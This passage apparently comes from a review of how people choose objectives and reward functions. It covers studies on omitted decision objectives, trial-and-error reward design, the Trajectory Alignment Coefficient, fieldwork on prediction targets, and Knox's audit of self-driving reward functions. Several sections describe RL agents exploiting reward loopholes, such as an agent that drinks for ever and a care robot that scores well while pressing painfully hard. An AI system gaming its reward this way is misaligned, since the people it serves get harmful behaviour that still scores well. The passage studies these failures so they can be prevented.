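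Bond and colleagues conclude that returning to a decision several times is not enough. But the study had no comparison group with less time, and the earlier studies used a different decision and different master lists, so a week's thought may have helped somewhat. Even so, participants still omitted many objectives. This suggests that giving designers more time to think about a reward function would be a weak safeguard by itself.

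### Twelve executives at Seagate

The same paper describes a case from business. In the mid-1990s Seagate, a large maker of disc drives, had bought about a dozen software firms and wanted to combine them into one company with shared objectives. Seagate worked with Ralph Keeney, one of the paper's three authors, who had developed value-focused thinking. This approach starts with what people want to achieve and uses that to find and compare options, instead of starting from the options already available.

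Keeney talked to each of 12 executives for about an hour. He first asked about their hopes and plans for the new company. He then asked about categories they had barely touched, such as objectives for customers, shareholders and society, and about what they personally wanted from the company. Afterwards each executive received a written list of the objectives they had mentioned, with a diagram of how these were related, and could add to it or change it.

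The combined list had 39 specific objectives in eight categories, and the managers agreed that it represented what the company wanted. On average, an executive had named 14 of the 39, or 36%. Individual totals ranged from 8 to 23, and only one person had named more than half.

The 36% depends partly on how Keeney built the list. He pooled all the interviews, so an objective that only one executive mentioned counted as a miss for the other eleven, and interviewing more people could only have made the list longer. The managers also approved the list as a group, which is weaker evidence than if each had ticked every item privately.

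The record of which executives named which objectives can help a team decide how many people to ask. Three executives picked at random named, on average, 28 of the 39 objectives between them, and six named about 35. A team that asks a handful of colleagues to write separate lists might therefore find many more objectives than any one of them would alone, provided that the colleagues know different things, as these former heads of separate firms and their new managers presumably did.

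Category prompts had limited success in these interviews. Only six of the 12 executives named an objective for customers, and only one named an objective for society, even though Keeney raised society as a category. Perhaps the other 11 thought a software company had no special duty to society. Still, the result suggests that a heading such as "costs to others" may not produce entries, even from motivated people in conversation with an expert.

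### Thinking too narrowly and too shallowly

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, studied why people leave out objectives. They asked students to list their objectives for choosing a poster for their room, showed them a list of 36 more, and then asked why they had missed some. Of the 78 who gave a usable explanation, 49% described thinking too narrowly, with answers such as "got too focused and closed my mind around only a few things". Another 36% described thinking too shallowly, with answers such as "not thinking it through". These answers are only suggestive, because people are often wrong about the causes of their own lapses and the students read in the question that such gaps were common.

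The researchers also reanalysed the 2008 data. They divided each master list into four categories, such as "develop professional skills" for the internships, and ranked the categories for each student by how many self-generated objectives each contained. In the first business-school study, students averaged 2.60 self-generated objectives in their fullest category and 0.58 in their emptiest. The researchers calculated that these averages would have been 1.84 and 1.36 if categories made no difference, and concluded that the students had concentrated on some categories and neglected others.

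That calculation does not allow for the ranking of the categories. Someone who remembers objectives at random will still remember more from some categories than others, and the ranking puts the category with the most first. Suppose a student ticks 14 items, spread across the categories as 4, 4, 3 and 3, and had thought of 6 of them at random. On average, the fullest category would contain 2.5 of those six and the emptiest 0.6. These are close to the figures for the real students, so the reanalysis provides little evidence of narrow thinking.

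The evidence for shallow thinking is simpler. Even in their fullest categories, students had missed many of the objectives that they later ticked.

Narrow and shallow thinking would call for different remedies. If people are stuck in one category, naming other categories may help. Bond and colleagues cite memory experiments in which people recalled more items from a list when given the category names. If people stop too soon, they may only need a reason to continue. In one experiment by the psychologist Endel Tulving, people who had apparently recalled all the words they could from a list remembered more when he asked them to start again. Recalling a word list is easier to score than working out what one wants, so Bond and colleagues tested both remedies on real decisions.

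### Which prompts help

In the first experiment, 20 doctoral students listed their objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. They then received a page with five headings: academic and personal objectives as a student, professional and personal objectives after graduating, and "other". On average, they listed 7.25 objectives before seeing the headings and added 4.5 afterward. They rated the additions nearly as important as the original objectives, at 7.3 versus 7.7 on a nine-point scale.

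The gain looks smaller when measured against the master list. The additions covered only 2.9 more of the 21.9 items that students ticked, leaving about nine they had not thought of in either attempt. Because every student received the headings, the experiment could not separate the effect of the headings from that of a second attempt.

In the next experiment, 158 new business students had only one attempt to list their objectives for choosing a school. Some were given a blank page, some a page divided into professional benefits, professional costs, personal benefits, personal costs and "other", and some a page that began with four sample objectives.

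| Page | Objectives listed | Objectives missed |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Five headings | 12.7 | 7.9 |
| Four samples | 12.2, including the samples | 10.8 |

Students given the headings wrote more than students given a blank page, but they missed as many objectives. Bond and colleagues infer that the headings made the lists more specific but not more complete. A designer who answers a set of category prompts might likewise write a longer document without covering more considerations.

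The sample objectives seem to have done harm, since students who saw them missed about three more objectives than the others did. After an adjustment for the samples that students would have thought of anyway, their lists were not reliably longer than those of students who started with a blank page. This fits a known effect in memory research, in which seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. Three of the four samples were also about prestige ("school reputation", "school ranking" and "faculty reputation"), so they may have drawn attention to that kind of objective.

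The size of the harm is uncertain because the paper does not explain how the researchers counted the samples when a student ticked them on the master list. Students who started with a blank page thought of an average of 2.24 of the four samples on their own. If the researchers counted the samples as missed for students who had received them, that could account for most of the difference between the two groups. The safer conclusion is that the samples did not help. A checklist for reward functions that opens with a few worked examples, such as speed and fuel use, might have a similar effect, but these experiments did not involve reward functions.

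The largest experiment involved 295 business students who were choosing an internship or had recently chosen one. They first listed 6.39 objectives on average, and the two groups did equally well. The researchers then gave each student one of six prompts at random. Five began with a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives on the first attempt, that the ones they miss are just as important, and that most people can find more with little extra effort.

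| Prompt | Objectives added, on average | Students who added at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

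The plain request had almost no effect. Four out of five students added nothing to their list, which is discouraging for reviews that end by asking "have we missed anything?" The warning alone led students to add five times as many objectives. With higher targets, students added about 0.3 more objectives for each extra one requested, but they fell well short of the target of nine.

Headings added little to the warning. The difference between 3.56 and 2.77 was not statistically reliable, but with about 50 students per prompt, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The headings also had less room to help because the warning had already led most students to keep looking.

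The fault-tree instructions also included a warning, but it was vague and did not prevent the errors. People in those experiments only had to estimate a percentage, whereas the internship students learned roughly how much people miss and then had to write down more objectives. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show which of these differences mattered.

The table counts only the objectives students wrote down, and the paper does not report how many objectives on the master list each group still missed. In the experiment with the five headings, students listed more objectives but missed no fewer of those on the master list, so some of the additions here may also be more specific versions of earlier entries. Students might also have padded their lists because they had just read that most people can add more. However, they rated the added objectives about as highly as the original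 ones (7.23 compared with 7.28), which makes trivial padding unlikely. Repetition is still possible, because someone who lists the same important concern twice will rate it highly both times.

From these results, Bond and colleagues recommend that people first list their objectives alone, then try to roughly double the list, perhaps with the help of categories, and look at a master list last. A target of six, which would have nearly doubled the students' lists, in practice lengthened them by about 60%. Leaving the master list until last is plausible advice given the result for sample objectives, but people saw it last in all the experiments, so none of them tested showing it earlier.

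### Real concerns or suggestions?

The estimate that people miss half their objectives depends on which items they tick on a master list. A student who ticks "allows me to meet interesting people" may be remembering a real wish, or may find it hard to reject something so agreeable. In the second case, the list has given the student a concern they didn't have before.

Some of the evidence suggests that people tick objectives they really care about. Students in the 2008 studies left about half of each master list unticked, and they answered anonymously, so they had little reason to show off. Several days after ticking the items, the internship students rated their recognised objectives at 6.8. They gave only 2.9 to a bogus objective, "allows me to mentor other employees", which nobody had listed, and 4.7 to a more ordinary one about improving communication skills, which only five people had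 ticked.

These comparisons are weaker than they look. The bogus objective was not on the master list, so its low rating shows that students paid attention when rating the items, but not that they would have left it unticked earlier. Most students had already left the objective about communication skills unticked, so its lower rating is unsurprising. A better test would put plausible but irrelevant items on the master list and count how many people tick them. It would also help to ask what people would give up for each objective, since ticking a box requires no sacrifice. A student who would accept lower pay to meet interesting people clearly cares about meeting them.

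The count also depends on how the researchers divided up the master list. The internship list has separate items for improving a résumé, working at a respected company and taking pride in a prestigious internship. A student who wrote "prestige" and matched it to only one of these would appear to have missed the other two. Bond and colleagues believe that most matching errors instead gave students too much credit, because students matched generously. One student matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to an item about networking contacts, and so received credit for an objective they had probably not thought of.

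The researchers wrote the master lists themselves, with help from former business students for the school decision and from the participants' own answers for the internship. The items therefore have some grounding in what such people care about, but the studies could not detect anything that both the researchers and their sources had overlooked. For the first study, the researchers, three specialists in decision-making, listed 28 reasons for choosing a business school. Participants wrote in an average of 1.8 objectives that were not on the list. Enough of them mentioned the school's ranking, the diversity of students and staff, and the support of alumni that the researchers added these for the next study.

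The basic finding has held up across several decisions, since the 2010 experiments found gaps of similar size for dissertations and business schools. But the same three researchers did all of this work, and almost all the participants were business students in the United States, so the proportion of one half may not apply to engineers writing reward functions. The experiments are better evidence that a knowledgeable person's first list is likely to have important gaps than of how large those gaps will be.

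### From a longer list to a better decision

None of the studies measured whether people who thought of more objectives made better decisions, and Bond and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of this. They cite a 1998 study by Nutt in which organisations made better decisions when they considered a wider set of criteria. That finding supports the general idea but does not show that any of Bond and colleagues' prompts improves decisions.

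Any improvement in decisions from helping people list their objectives would be hard to measure. A student who attends one business school never finds out how another would have turned out. The natural standard for a good choice is how well it serves the student's objectives, but the experiments suggest that students cannot reliably say what those are. Bond and colleagues propose giving people a hypothetical decision and testing whether help with their objectives makes them less likely to violate the rules of rational choice.

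The test would be easier for a training objective. A team could write one version before seeing a prompt and another afterwards, train the same system on each, and ask people who did not know which was which to judge the behaviour. This would test every step from the prompt to the trained system's behaviour, which matters because a good list can still lead to a bad objective, as the theory of weights and the experiment with chest X-rays showed.

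Some recognised objectives do not belong in a training objective. Decision analysts distinguish fundamental objectives, which someone wants for their own sake, from means objectives, which matter because they lead to something else. For a student who only wants a higher salary, learning more is a means objective. The 2008 studies counted both kinds together because the same item can be a means for one person and an end for another. Bond and colleagues advise including only fundamental objectives in a formal objective function, since otherwise it counts some consequences twice.

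In the car example, smooth braking may matter only because it makes passengers comfortable. If so, a reward function that gives full weight to both puts too much weight on comfort. Designers sometimes add terms for means on purpose to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping, but a master list that mixes means and ends could lead them to do it by accident. A simple remedy from Keeney's interview method is to ask "why is this important?" about each entry until the answer is something people want for its own sake.

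Decision analysts can also leave some fundamental objectives out of the formula. Bond and colleagues describe a hypothetical decision with 30 objectives, of which only five enter the final formal analysis, while others help to generate options or screen out poor ones. Such omissions do little harm because a person reads the result and can reject an option that scores well but is obviously unacceptable for another reason. No one checks the result at each step of a system's training, so the same kind of omission can be serious in a training objective.

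### When the objectives belong to other people

All participants in these experiments listed their own objectives or their company's. Designers usually have to list other people's objectives as well, and the experiments provide much less guidance on that.

A master list helped the students because they already knew what they wanted and only needed a reminder. They could judge with some authority whether each item applied to them. An engineer who reads "waiting time at crossings" has to guess how much it matters to a parent with a pushchair. The engineer may miss something important or tick something pedestrians don't mind, and the matching procedure would reveal neither mistake. A warning that people miss half their objectives may also work less well, because thinking harder won't help engineers recall what they never knew. A longer list from a language model has the same limit if the engineer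 alone decides which items are relevant.

An alternative is to ask the people affected. Bond and colleagues recommend that public agencies first have each stakeholder list their objectives separately, with the same prompts and warnings as anyone else. The agency then combines the lists, removes duplicates, and shows every stakeholder how it accounted for what they wrote. Stakeholders write their lists before any group discussion because discussion can draw people away from their own ideas and towards those they hear. Bond and colleagues base this recommendation on their experiments with individuals, and none of the experiments tested it with stakeholders.

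The prompts matter because stakeholders are also likely to miss many of their own objectives. Bond and colleagues warn that a model built from the factors people say are important will often omit several other important ones. A developer who interviews a few pedestrians and records only their first answers could therefore leave out much of what pedestrians care about, yet believe the consultation was complete.

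Someone also has to decide whom to ask, and can overlook a whole group of people as easily as a single objective. For example, the makers of the robot vacuum cleaner would have known to interview people who sleep on the floor only if they had realised that some of their customers did.

Combining the lists is also harder when people want different things. The Seagate executives worked for the same company and readily accepted the combined list. Drivers who want to save four minutes and residents who want a quiet street could both find their wishes on such a list and still disagree about the training objective, because the list does not specify how much weight each wish gets.

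## Studies of practitioners choosing objectives

The students in those experiments never had to turn their lists into a formula. Other researchers have studied people who must, including practitioners who write reward functions and teams that decide what a model should predict. Few of these researchers were looking for omitted considerations, so their studies differ in which kinds of omission they can reveal.

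### Designing by trial and error

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 people at two large companies and two American universities who had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two of them (92%) had refined their latest one by trial and error, training a system and then changing the function in response to the results. Knox and colleagues had earlier found the same practice in published research on self-driving cars.

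Respondents could name more than one way of writing the first version. Fifteen had used intuition about how the system would learn. Fifteen had started with someone else's function, along with anything its author had left out. Only ten had started by specifying a performance objective for the task.

Eighteen respondents judged their functions by watching the system's behaviour after training, and 15 by plotting a performance measure. These checks can reveal some omissions, and seven respondents had seen their system exploit a loophole, which they then closed. But designers can only react to what the simulator contains and what they choose to look at. If the simulator for the car in the first section had no pedestrians, the school street would still look like a good route after any number of training runs.

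A consideration that nobody thought of therefore shows up in the survey only if omitting it caused visible trouble. Even then, readers cannot tell from the answers whether the loophole came from a missing term, a wrong weight or a poor proxy. The survey had no questions about considerations that respondents could not measure or that somebody had overruled.

Language models now do some of the work of choosing objectives. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward functions, trains a simulated robot on them, and revises the most promising ones. Additional rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because most of the functions were weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. A term missing from the first version could therefore easily stay missing.

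In one of the simulations, a care robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. Contact force is hard to see on video, so someone judging the robot by watching it could also miss the problem.

### An agent that drinks for ever

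Booth and colleagues also observed 30 people designing a reward function for a known goal. The participants came from four American universities, and all had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Most were PhD students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. They had an hour to solve a small task called Hungry-Thirsty.

The agent, a simulated creature, lives on a square grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. The grid was 6 by 6 for the first 12 participants and 4 by 4 for the rest. At each of 200 steps the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

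Each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A function that simply restates the goal gives 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 when it is. All the available algorithms could learn from that function, but one participant wrote [-1.0, 0.3, -0.35, 1.0] instead:

| State of the agent | Reward that restates the goal | Participant's reward |
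|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 |

The participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and being only hungry is better than being only thirsty. Each reward is plausible as a rating of a single state, but the agent maximises the total. If it stands at the water and drinks at every step, it is hungry but not thirsty and earns 0.3 per step.

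Suppose instead that it goes to eat and the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller grid. Suppose also that it arrives without becoming thirsty and eats for ten steps, the average time before thirst returns.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Participant's reward | Steps without hunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food | 9 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Eat until thirsty | 10 | 8.65 | 10 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −9.0 | 0 |
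| Drink | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Whole trip | 29 | 2.65 | 10 |
| Staying at the water instead | 29 | 8.7 | 0 |

The trip earns less than a third as much reward as staying, and on about six trips in ten the agent would become thirsty before it reached the food. The best policy under this function is therefore to drink for ever, as Booth and colleagues report. Changing the 0.3 to zero would not fix this, because the walk back loses more reward than the meal adds. The trip would then total −0.35, and staying would total zero.

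Quenching thirst is only a means objective here, but the participant's function rewards it as if it were an end.

About 83% of participants chose rewards by rating how good it is to be in each state, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up or how often the agent would visit a state. One participant who did warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. But that participant's own reward function gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when the food was far from the water.

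Booth and colleagues tested each submitted function by computing the best behaviour under it, so training could not have caused any failures. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the functions led to behaviour that served the true goal as well as possible. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did. The task required a function that worked in every layout, so the other 53% failed to encode it. Each training run used one randomly chosen layout, so participants who got easy layouts may never have seen the fault.

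Trial and error also led participants to fit their functions to a particular algorithm. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had tried another function that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, did much better than their final choice.

In a separate computation, the researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them achieved the true goal, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The rank correlation was 0.07, so a function's rank under one discount factor barely predicted its rank under the other. A designer who adds a term for a forgotten consideration might therefore blame the term for a drop in performance caused by the training settings.

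All the participants knew the true goal from the instructions, and a graph showed how well the agent was achieving it during training. They did not have to think of hunger, find a way to measure it, or persuade a manager that it mattered. The study therefore measured errors in encoding a goal and could not detect any of the three kinds of omission.

The result is still relevant to checklists, because participants began with what a completed checklist should provide, a list of the relevant considerations. A team with such a list must still write rewards whose total favours the right behaviour. About half of these participants failed to do that with only two factors, each of which was either true or false.

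### Checking totals against a person's ranking

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a check on reward functions that uses total reward instead of ratings of single states. It measures how well a person's ranking of several trajectories, which are records of what an agent did over time, agrees with their ranking by total reward. The coefficient ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs.

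Their example is a reward function that gives a car 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes once averages 4 points, so the function ranks this driver above the parked car. Most people would prefer the car to stay parked. The person's ranking matches the function's on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

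To test the coefficient, the researchers showed 11 practitioners 12 Hungry-Thirsty trajectories and a ranking that supposedly came from an expert on the task. In each round, participants saw two reward functions and chose the one that seemed to fit the expert's preferences better. Each participant worked under three conditions that offered different amounts of help.

| What participants saw | Chose the function that trained better agents | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
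|---|---|---|
| The two functions | 65% | 3.19 |
| The functions and their coefficients | 93% | 1.96 |
| The functions, coefficients and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Six of the 11 participants did no better than the 50% expected from guessing when they saw only the functions. Participants also took longer on average without the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically reliable, and the comparison left out the time needed to produce a ranking.

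The participants only chose between existing functions, which is easier than writing one. The ranking presented as an expert's came from the true goal, so it omitted nothing. Like the study with 30 participants, this one could not detect any of the three kinds of omission.

The coefficient could expose a missing term. The car company's function in the first section gave the school street −17 and the ring road −21. A resident who watched both trips might rank the ring road higher, and the coefficient for that pair would then be −1. Watching the trips could also bring to mind a consideration that nobody had thought of. But the set of trajectories would have to include a street with pedestrians, the recordings would have to show the pedestrians, and the person ranking the trips would have to care about them.

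In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), practitioners themselves adjusted reward functions for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. When they used the coefficient, their final functions produced more successful agents, and they rated the workload 30% lower. They still went through about 40 versions.

The check also needs enough rankings. In Hungry-Thirsty, twelve trajectories gave much the same result as 1,200. However, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that in a racing game the coefficient became reliable only with more preferences than its main experiments had collected.

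### Goals and rewards written by non-experts

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether people without training find it easier to state a goal than to assign numerical rewards. Its 15 participants were recruited online, and most had never taken an AI course. They watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they tried to write a goal and a reward function that would each produce the behaviour shown.

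Participants wrote a goal by ticking the facts that should be true at the end, such as the suitcase being in a certain place. They wrote a reward function by filling in a grid with points for taking a particular action while a particular fact was true. Each task had six or seven facts and four or five actions. The researchers then ran two variants with new participants.

| Version | Participants | Correct goals | Correct reward functions |
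|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos show when a fact stops being true | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Points depend on facts alone, one task only | 15 | 67% | 67% |

Goals scored low in the main study mostly because participants often included facts that were true only along the way, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it had put down by the end. Goals and reward functions scored about the same once the videos showed when facts stopped being true, but that version had only five participants. In another test, 15 people predicted behaviour from finished specifications and were correct for 93% of the goals and 91% of the reward functions.

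Participants in the main study did at least as well with reward functions as with goals, but they took about 80% longer to write a reward function than a goal, and 87% found goals easier.

Rani and colleagues had expected participants to leave out too much, but participants more often included too much. Three-quarters of the wrong goals in the main study contained facts that did not belong, and hardly any merely left facts out. This is weak evidence that non-experts rarely forget things, because the form displayed every relevant fact, much as a master list would, and the video showed the desired behaviour, so the study could not detect considerations that people had not thought of, had not measured or had overruled. People who are given a complete list may include items that don't belong in the objective, but the study had no comparison group that worked without a list.

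### How teams settle on what to predict

Outside experiments, the goal itself is often vague, and a team may redefine it several times. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019), one of the researchers worked for six months as a data scientist at DataVector, a pseudonym for a large American e-commerce company, and conducted more than 50 interviews. One of its subsidiaries, given the pseudonym CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of "leads", people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. CarCorp wanted to improve the quality of its leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

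| What counted as a good lead | Why the team moved on |
|---|---|
| One of high quality | Colleagues disagreed about what quality meant |
| One who could get a loan | Dealers had different rules for approving loans |
| One whom a particular dealer would approve | Few dealers shared their decisions |
| One with a credit score above 500 | The model could not predict this well, and the project stopped |

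The available data drove the last change of definition. CarCorp had processed almost two million leads in 2017 alone but had few records of dealers' decisions. It did have credit scores for about 10% of its leads, but only as ranges, because the law required a person's consent to obtain exact scores. The ranges came from several sources and overlapped, which made them awkward to use as labels. The cut-off of 500 came from market analysis and word of mouth, and spared the data scientist from reconciling most of the ranges.

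The models still did little better than a coin toss on ranges that included 500. The team considered buying more data from Experian, a credit bureau, but nobody could tell whether the data would help without buying it first. The team did not buy it.

Even earlier, the business team had narrowed the objective by agreeing that a good lead was one that brought the dealer business. None of the later definitions included whether the loan would be good for the borrower. Changing the label also affected who might get a loan. Matching leads to dealers gave nearly everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, whereas a cut-off of 500 could exclude everyone below it. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer, because it would have reproduced the dealers' past preferences, including any biases. They report that the team did not explicitly debate such ethical implications.

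Fieldwork like this can detect more than the other methods in this section. An observer can see a team give up on dealers' decisions because it has too little data (unmeasured), or hear the team decline to pay for better data that someone proposed (overruled). An observer may also notice that nobody mentions borrowers' interests, though silence doesn't prove that nobody thought of them. But this study covers only one project, which the researchers chose because the work of defining the problem was especially visible in it.

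Guerdan and colleagues' interviews with data scientists suggest that compromises in choosing a prediction target are common. The interviewees weighed a target's validity, meaning how well it captures what the team cares about, against accuracy, simplicity, cost and how easily others could use it elsewhere. They were often flexible about validity but stricter about accuracy. One would go ahead with a project only if the model reached an AUC of 0.7. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that data scientists set firm limits on accuracy because they can measure it with a single number, while judging validity takes several kinds of evidence. Before anyone reviews the project, a team can therefore have passed over a more relevant target for one that is easier to predict.

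Some interviewees also reused other people's targets and measures, as the 15 survey respondents had reused reward functions. One proposed predicting whether students' college grades would average above 3.0, because other admissions projects had done so. Another adopted the most prominent accuracy measure for essay scoring and ended up with a model that almost never gave the top mark. Some students rewrote their essays as many as 60 times trying to get a perfect score.

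Interviews can reveal unmeasured or overruled considerations if people remember them and are willing to discuss them. Interviews can reveal considerations that no one thought of at the time only if later problems exposed them, as the students' rewriting did.

Deadlines probably narrow objectives further, but the evidence is indirect. *Agile Management for Machine Learning* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports that teams working in short fixed periods, such as two weeks, struggle to fit in data preparation and experiments. Such a team might well choose a target it already has data for. The review does not examine how teams choose objectives, so it provides no direct evidence of any of the three kinds of omission.

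Teams can also make important choices after modelling has begun. Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, traced 15 months of work on a Brazilian government system that sorts citizens' policy proposals by theme. They reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria from 43 project records, then interviewed six people involved to check and fill in the history. Only 40% of the 95 had been formally recorded. Most of the requirements emerged from experiments, model outputs and connecting the system to others.

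The most important choice was the set of themes, because these labels defined a correct answer. The initial requirements did not specify a vocabulary. When the team asked for one, a standard list of subjects used across the federal administration was suggested. The list was at first a point of comparison, but it became the standard for judging the model's themes. It had official standing and matched the terms that managers use in their reports, but it differed greatly from the language of the citizens who wrote the proposals. Those citizens were also potential users, because the team hoped to recommend proposals to them as well.

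Ferreira and colleagues combined records with interviews, which let them find considerations that people had acted on without writing them down, as well as some that the project could not measure or had set aside. They also searched the interviews for 23 topics from earlier research and found no passage even partly about discrimination or bias. The project team may not have thought of it, or the interview questions may not have prompted them to mention it. One of the researchers had worked on the system, which gave them unusual access but also meant they were analysing decisions that this researcher had taken part in.

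A checklist completed at the start of this project would have come before the choice of themes. No requirements document recorded that choice, so a later reviewer would have had to piece it together from scripts, presentations and meeting notes.

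## Audits of published objectives against a fixed list of checks

An outsider can review a published reward function without searching through scripts and meeting notes. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021; journal version 2023), Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every such paper they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They chose ten arbitrarily for close study and wrote to the authors for details missing from the papers.

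### The eight checks

| Check | Sign of trouble | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The function rewards a way of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, instead of a result | Remove the shaping, or define it separately and use a safe method |
| Preference orderings | People agree that one trip is better than another, but it scores lower | Change the function so that the order matches |
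| Indifference points | Driving scores higher than staying parked even at a crash rate people would not tolerate | Change the function to match the risk people accept |
| Learnable loopholes | The trained system keeps doing something undesirable that earns reward | Stop rewarding it |
| Missing attributes | An outcome people care about does not affect the total | Add it |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | Remove the overlap |
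| Trial-and-error design | The designers tuned the function until the system performed well | Use observed behaviour only to measure outcomes better, or to tune separate shaping rewards |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward function, discount factor, termination conditions or time step | Write out the whole problem and the reasons for each choice |

A function that fails any of the top four checks has a definite problem. Failing one of the bottom four, which include the check for missing attributes, is only a warning to look further.

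Reward shaping is risky because a system may pursue the intermediate rewards at the expense of the goal. In a lecture, Knox describes an agent on a grid that earns one point for each step towards its goal and nothing for other steps. The agent could collect points forever by stepping back and forth. Potential-based shaping avoids this by giving every position a score and rewarding the agent with the change in score at each step. Without discounting, a step away from the goal then loses exactly what the step towards it earned. Muslimani and colleagues proved that, in tasks with no fixed end, this kind of shaping does not change the ranking of behaviours by total reward if those behaviours begin from the same starting conditions.

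Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in 13 of the 19 publications, and arguably in two more. Eight of the 13 were among the ten they studied closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or gave any guarantee that it was safe. One rewarded a car in a racing game for staying near the middle of the track, and its authors acknowledged that this kept the car from taking the best line. Another penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

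The racing car's reward function also came closest in the sample to having a loophole that a system could learn to exploit. Knox and colleagues suspect that trial and error had removed the more obvious loopholes, since all eight teams that described their design process had tuned their functions by trial and error. They called such tuning "ill-advised" in the 2021 version of the paper. In the journal version, they say only that it has unexamined consequences, and they accept that designers may revise a function when they learn something new about what they want by observing the system.

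Redundant attributes count the same outcome twice. For example, a function that penalises both collisions and repair bills counts damage to the car twice. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to objects and repairs, and counting repairs only once. Only one of the ten closely studied papers published a complete specification of its problem.

### Missing attributes

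Knox and colleagues do not report how many attributes are missing, but their appendix prints the ten reward functions, so anyone can compare them with the paper's list of what matters in driving. None has a term for fuel or pollution. Two subtract points for driving on the pavement and several subtract points for hitting someone, but none has a term for making a pedestrian wait or jump back. One subtracts 0.1 points for each step in which the car changes speed, to encourage smooth driving.

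The reward function published in 2017 with CARLA, a driving simulator, has no term for passenger comfort. It adds one point for each metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained, and subtracts 0.05 points for each km/h lost. It also subtracts points for collision damage and for leaving the lane. A one-kilometre trip that starts from a standstill and ends at 60 km/h without incident scores 1,000 + 3 = 1,003. If the car brakes hard ten times on the way and regains its speed each time, the trip still scores 1,003 because the gains and losses in speed cancel out.

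A reviewer can test any suspected omission in this way, by comparing two trips that differ only in that respect, but somebody has to suspect it first. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) suggests another possible source of clues. It compared driving systems trained with three different reward functions but the same network design and data, and found that the reward's content affected how much attention the networks gave to different parts of the scene. If a trained car gave little attention to pedestrians, a reviewer might suspect a missing term, but only after thinking to check.

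Leaving a listed item out of a reward function can be reasonable. For example, one of the ten functions covers a junction crossing of about 20 metres, where fuel hardly matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that designers should not treat attributes as a fixed checklist, because extra terms make tuning harder, can conflict with one another and may obscure the main task. This is a good reason to omit some items, but designers can still read the whole list before deciding which ones.

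Adding a missing attribute can also be harder than naming it. Knox and colleagues tried to define progress towards the destination as the share of the route completed. By that measure, a car that always stops halfway does as well on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. They would much prefer the car that cancels. For cases with too many missing attributes to add, they mention a proposal by Amodei and colleagues to penalise the system for its overall impact on its surroundings, but warn that this may have some of the same problems as reward shaping.

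### Crashing or staying parked

In his lecture, Knox calls comparing preference orderings the most powerful method he knows for finding faults in a reward function. It needs only two trips that people would rank in the same order. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays safely parked. They applied this test to nine of the ten reward functions, leaving out one from a task in which collisions appeared to be impossible. Seven of the nine gave the trip that ended in a crash a higher total reward than staying parked.

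The table shows undiscounted totals for five of the nine functions. Only the order within each row matters, because the functions use different scales.

| Task | Crashes halfway | Never moves | Arrives safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving (CARLA, 2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
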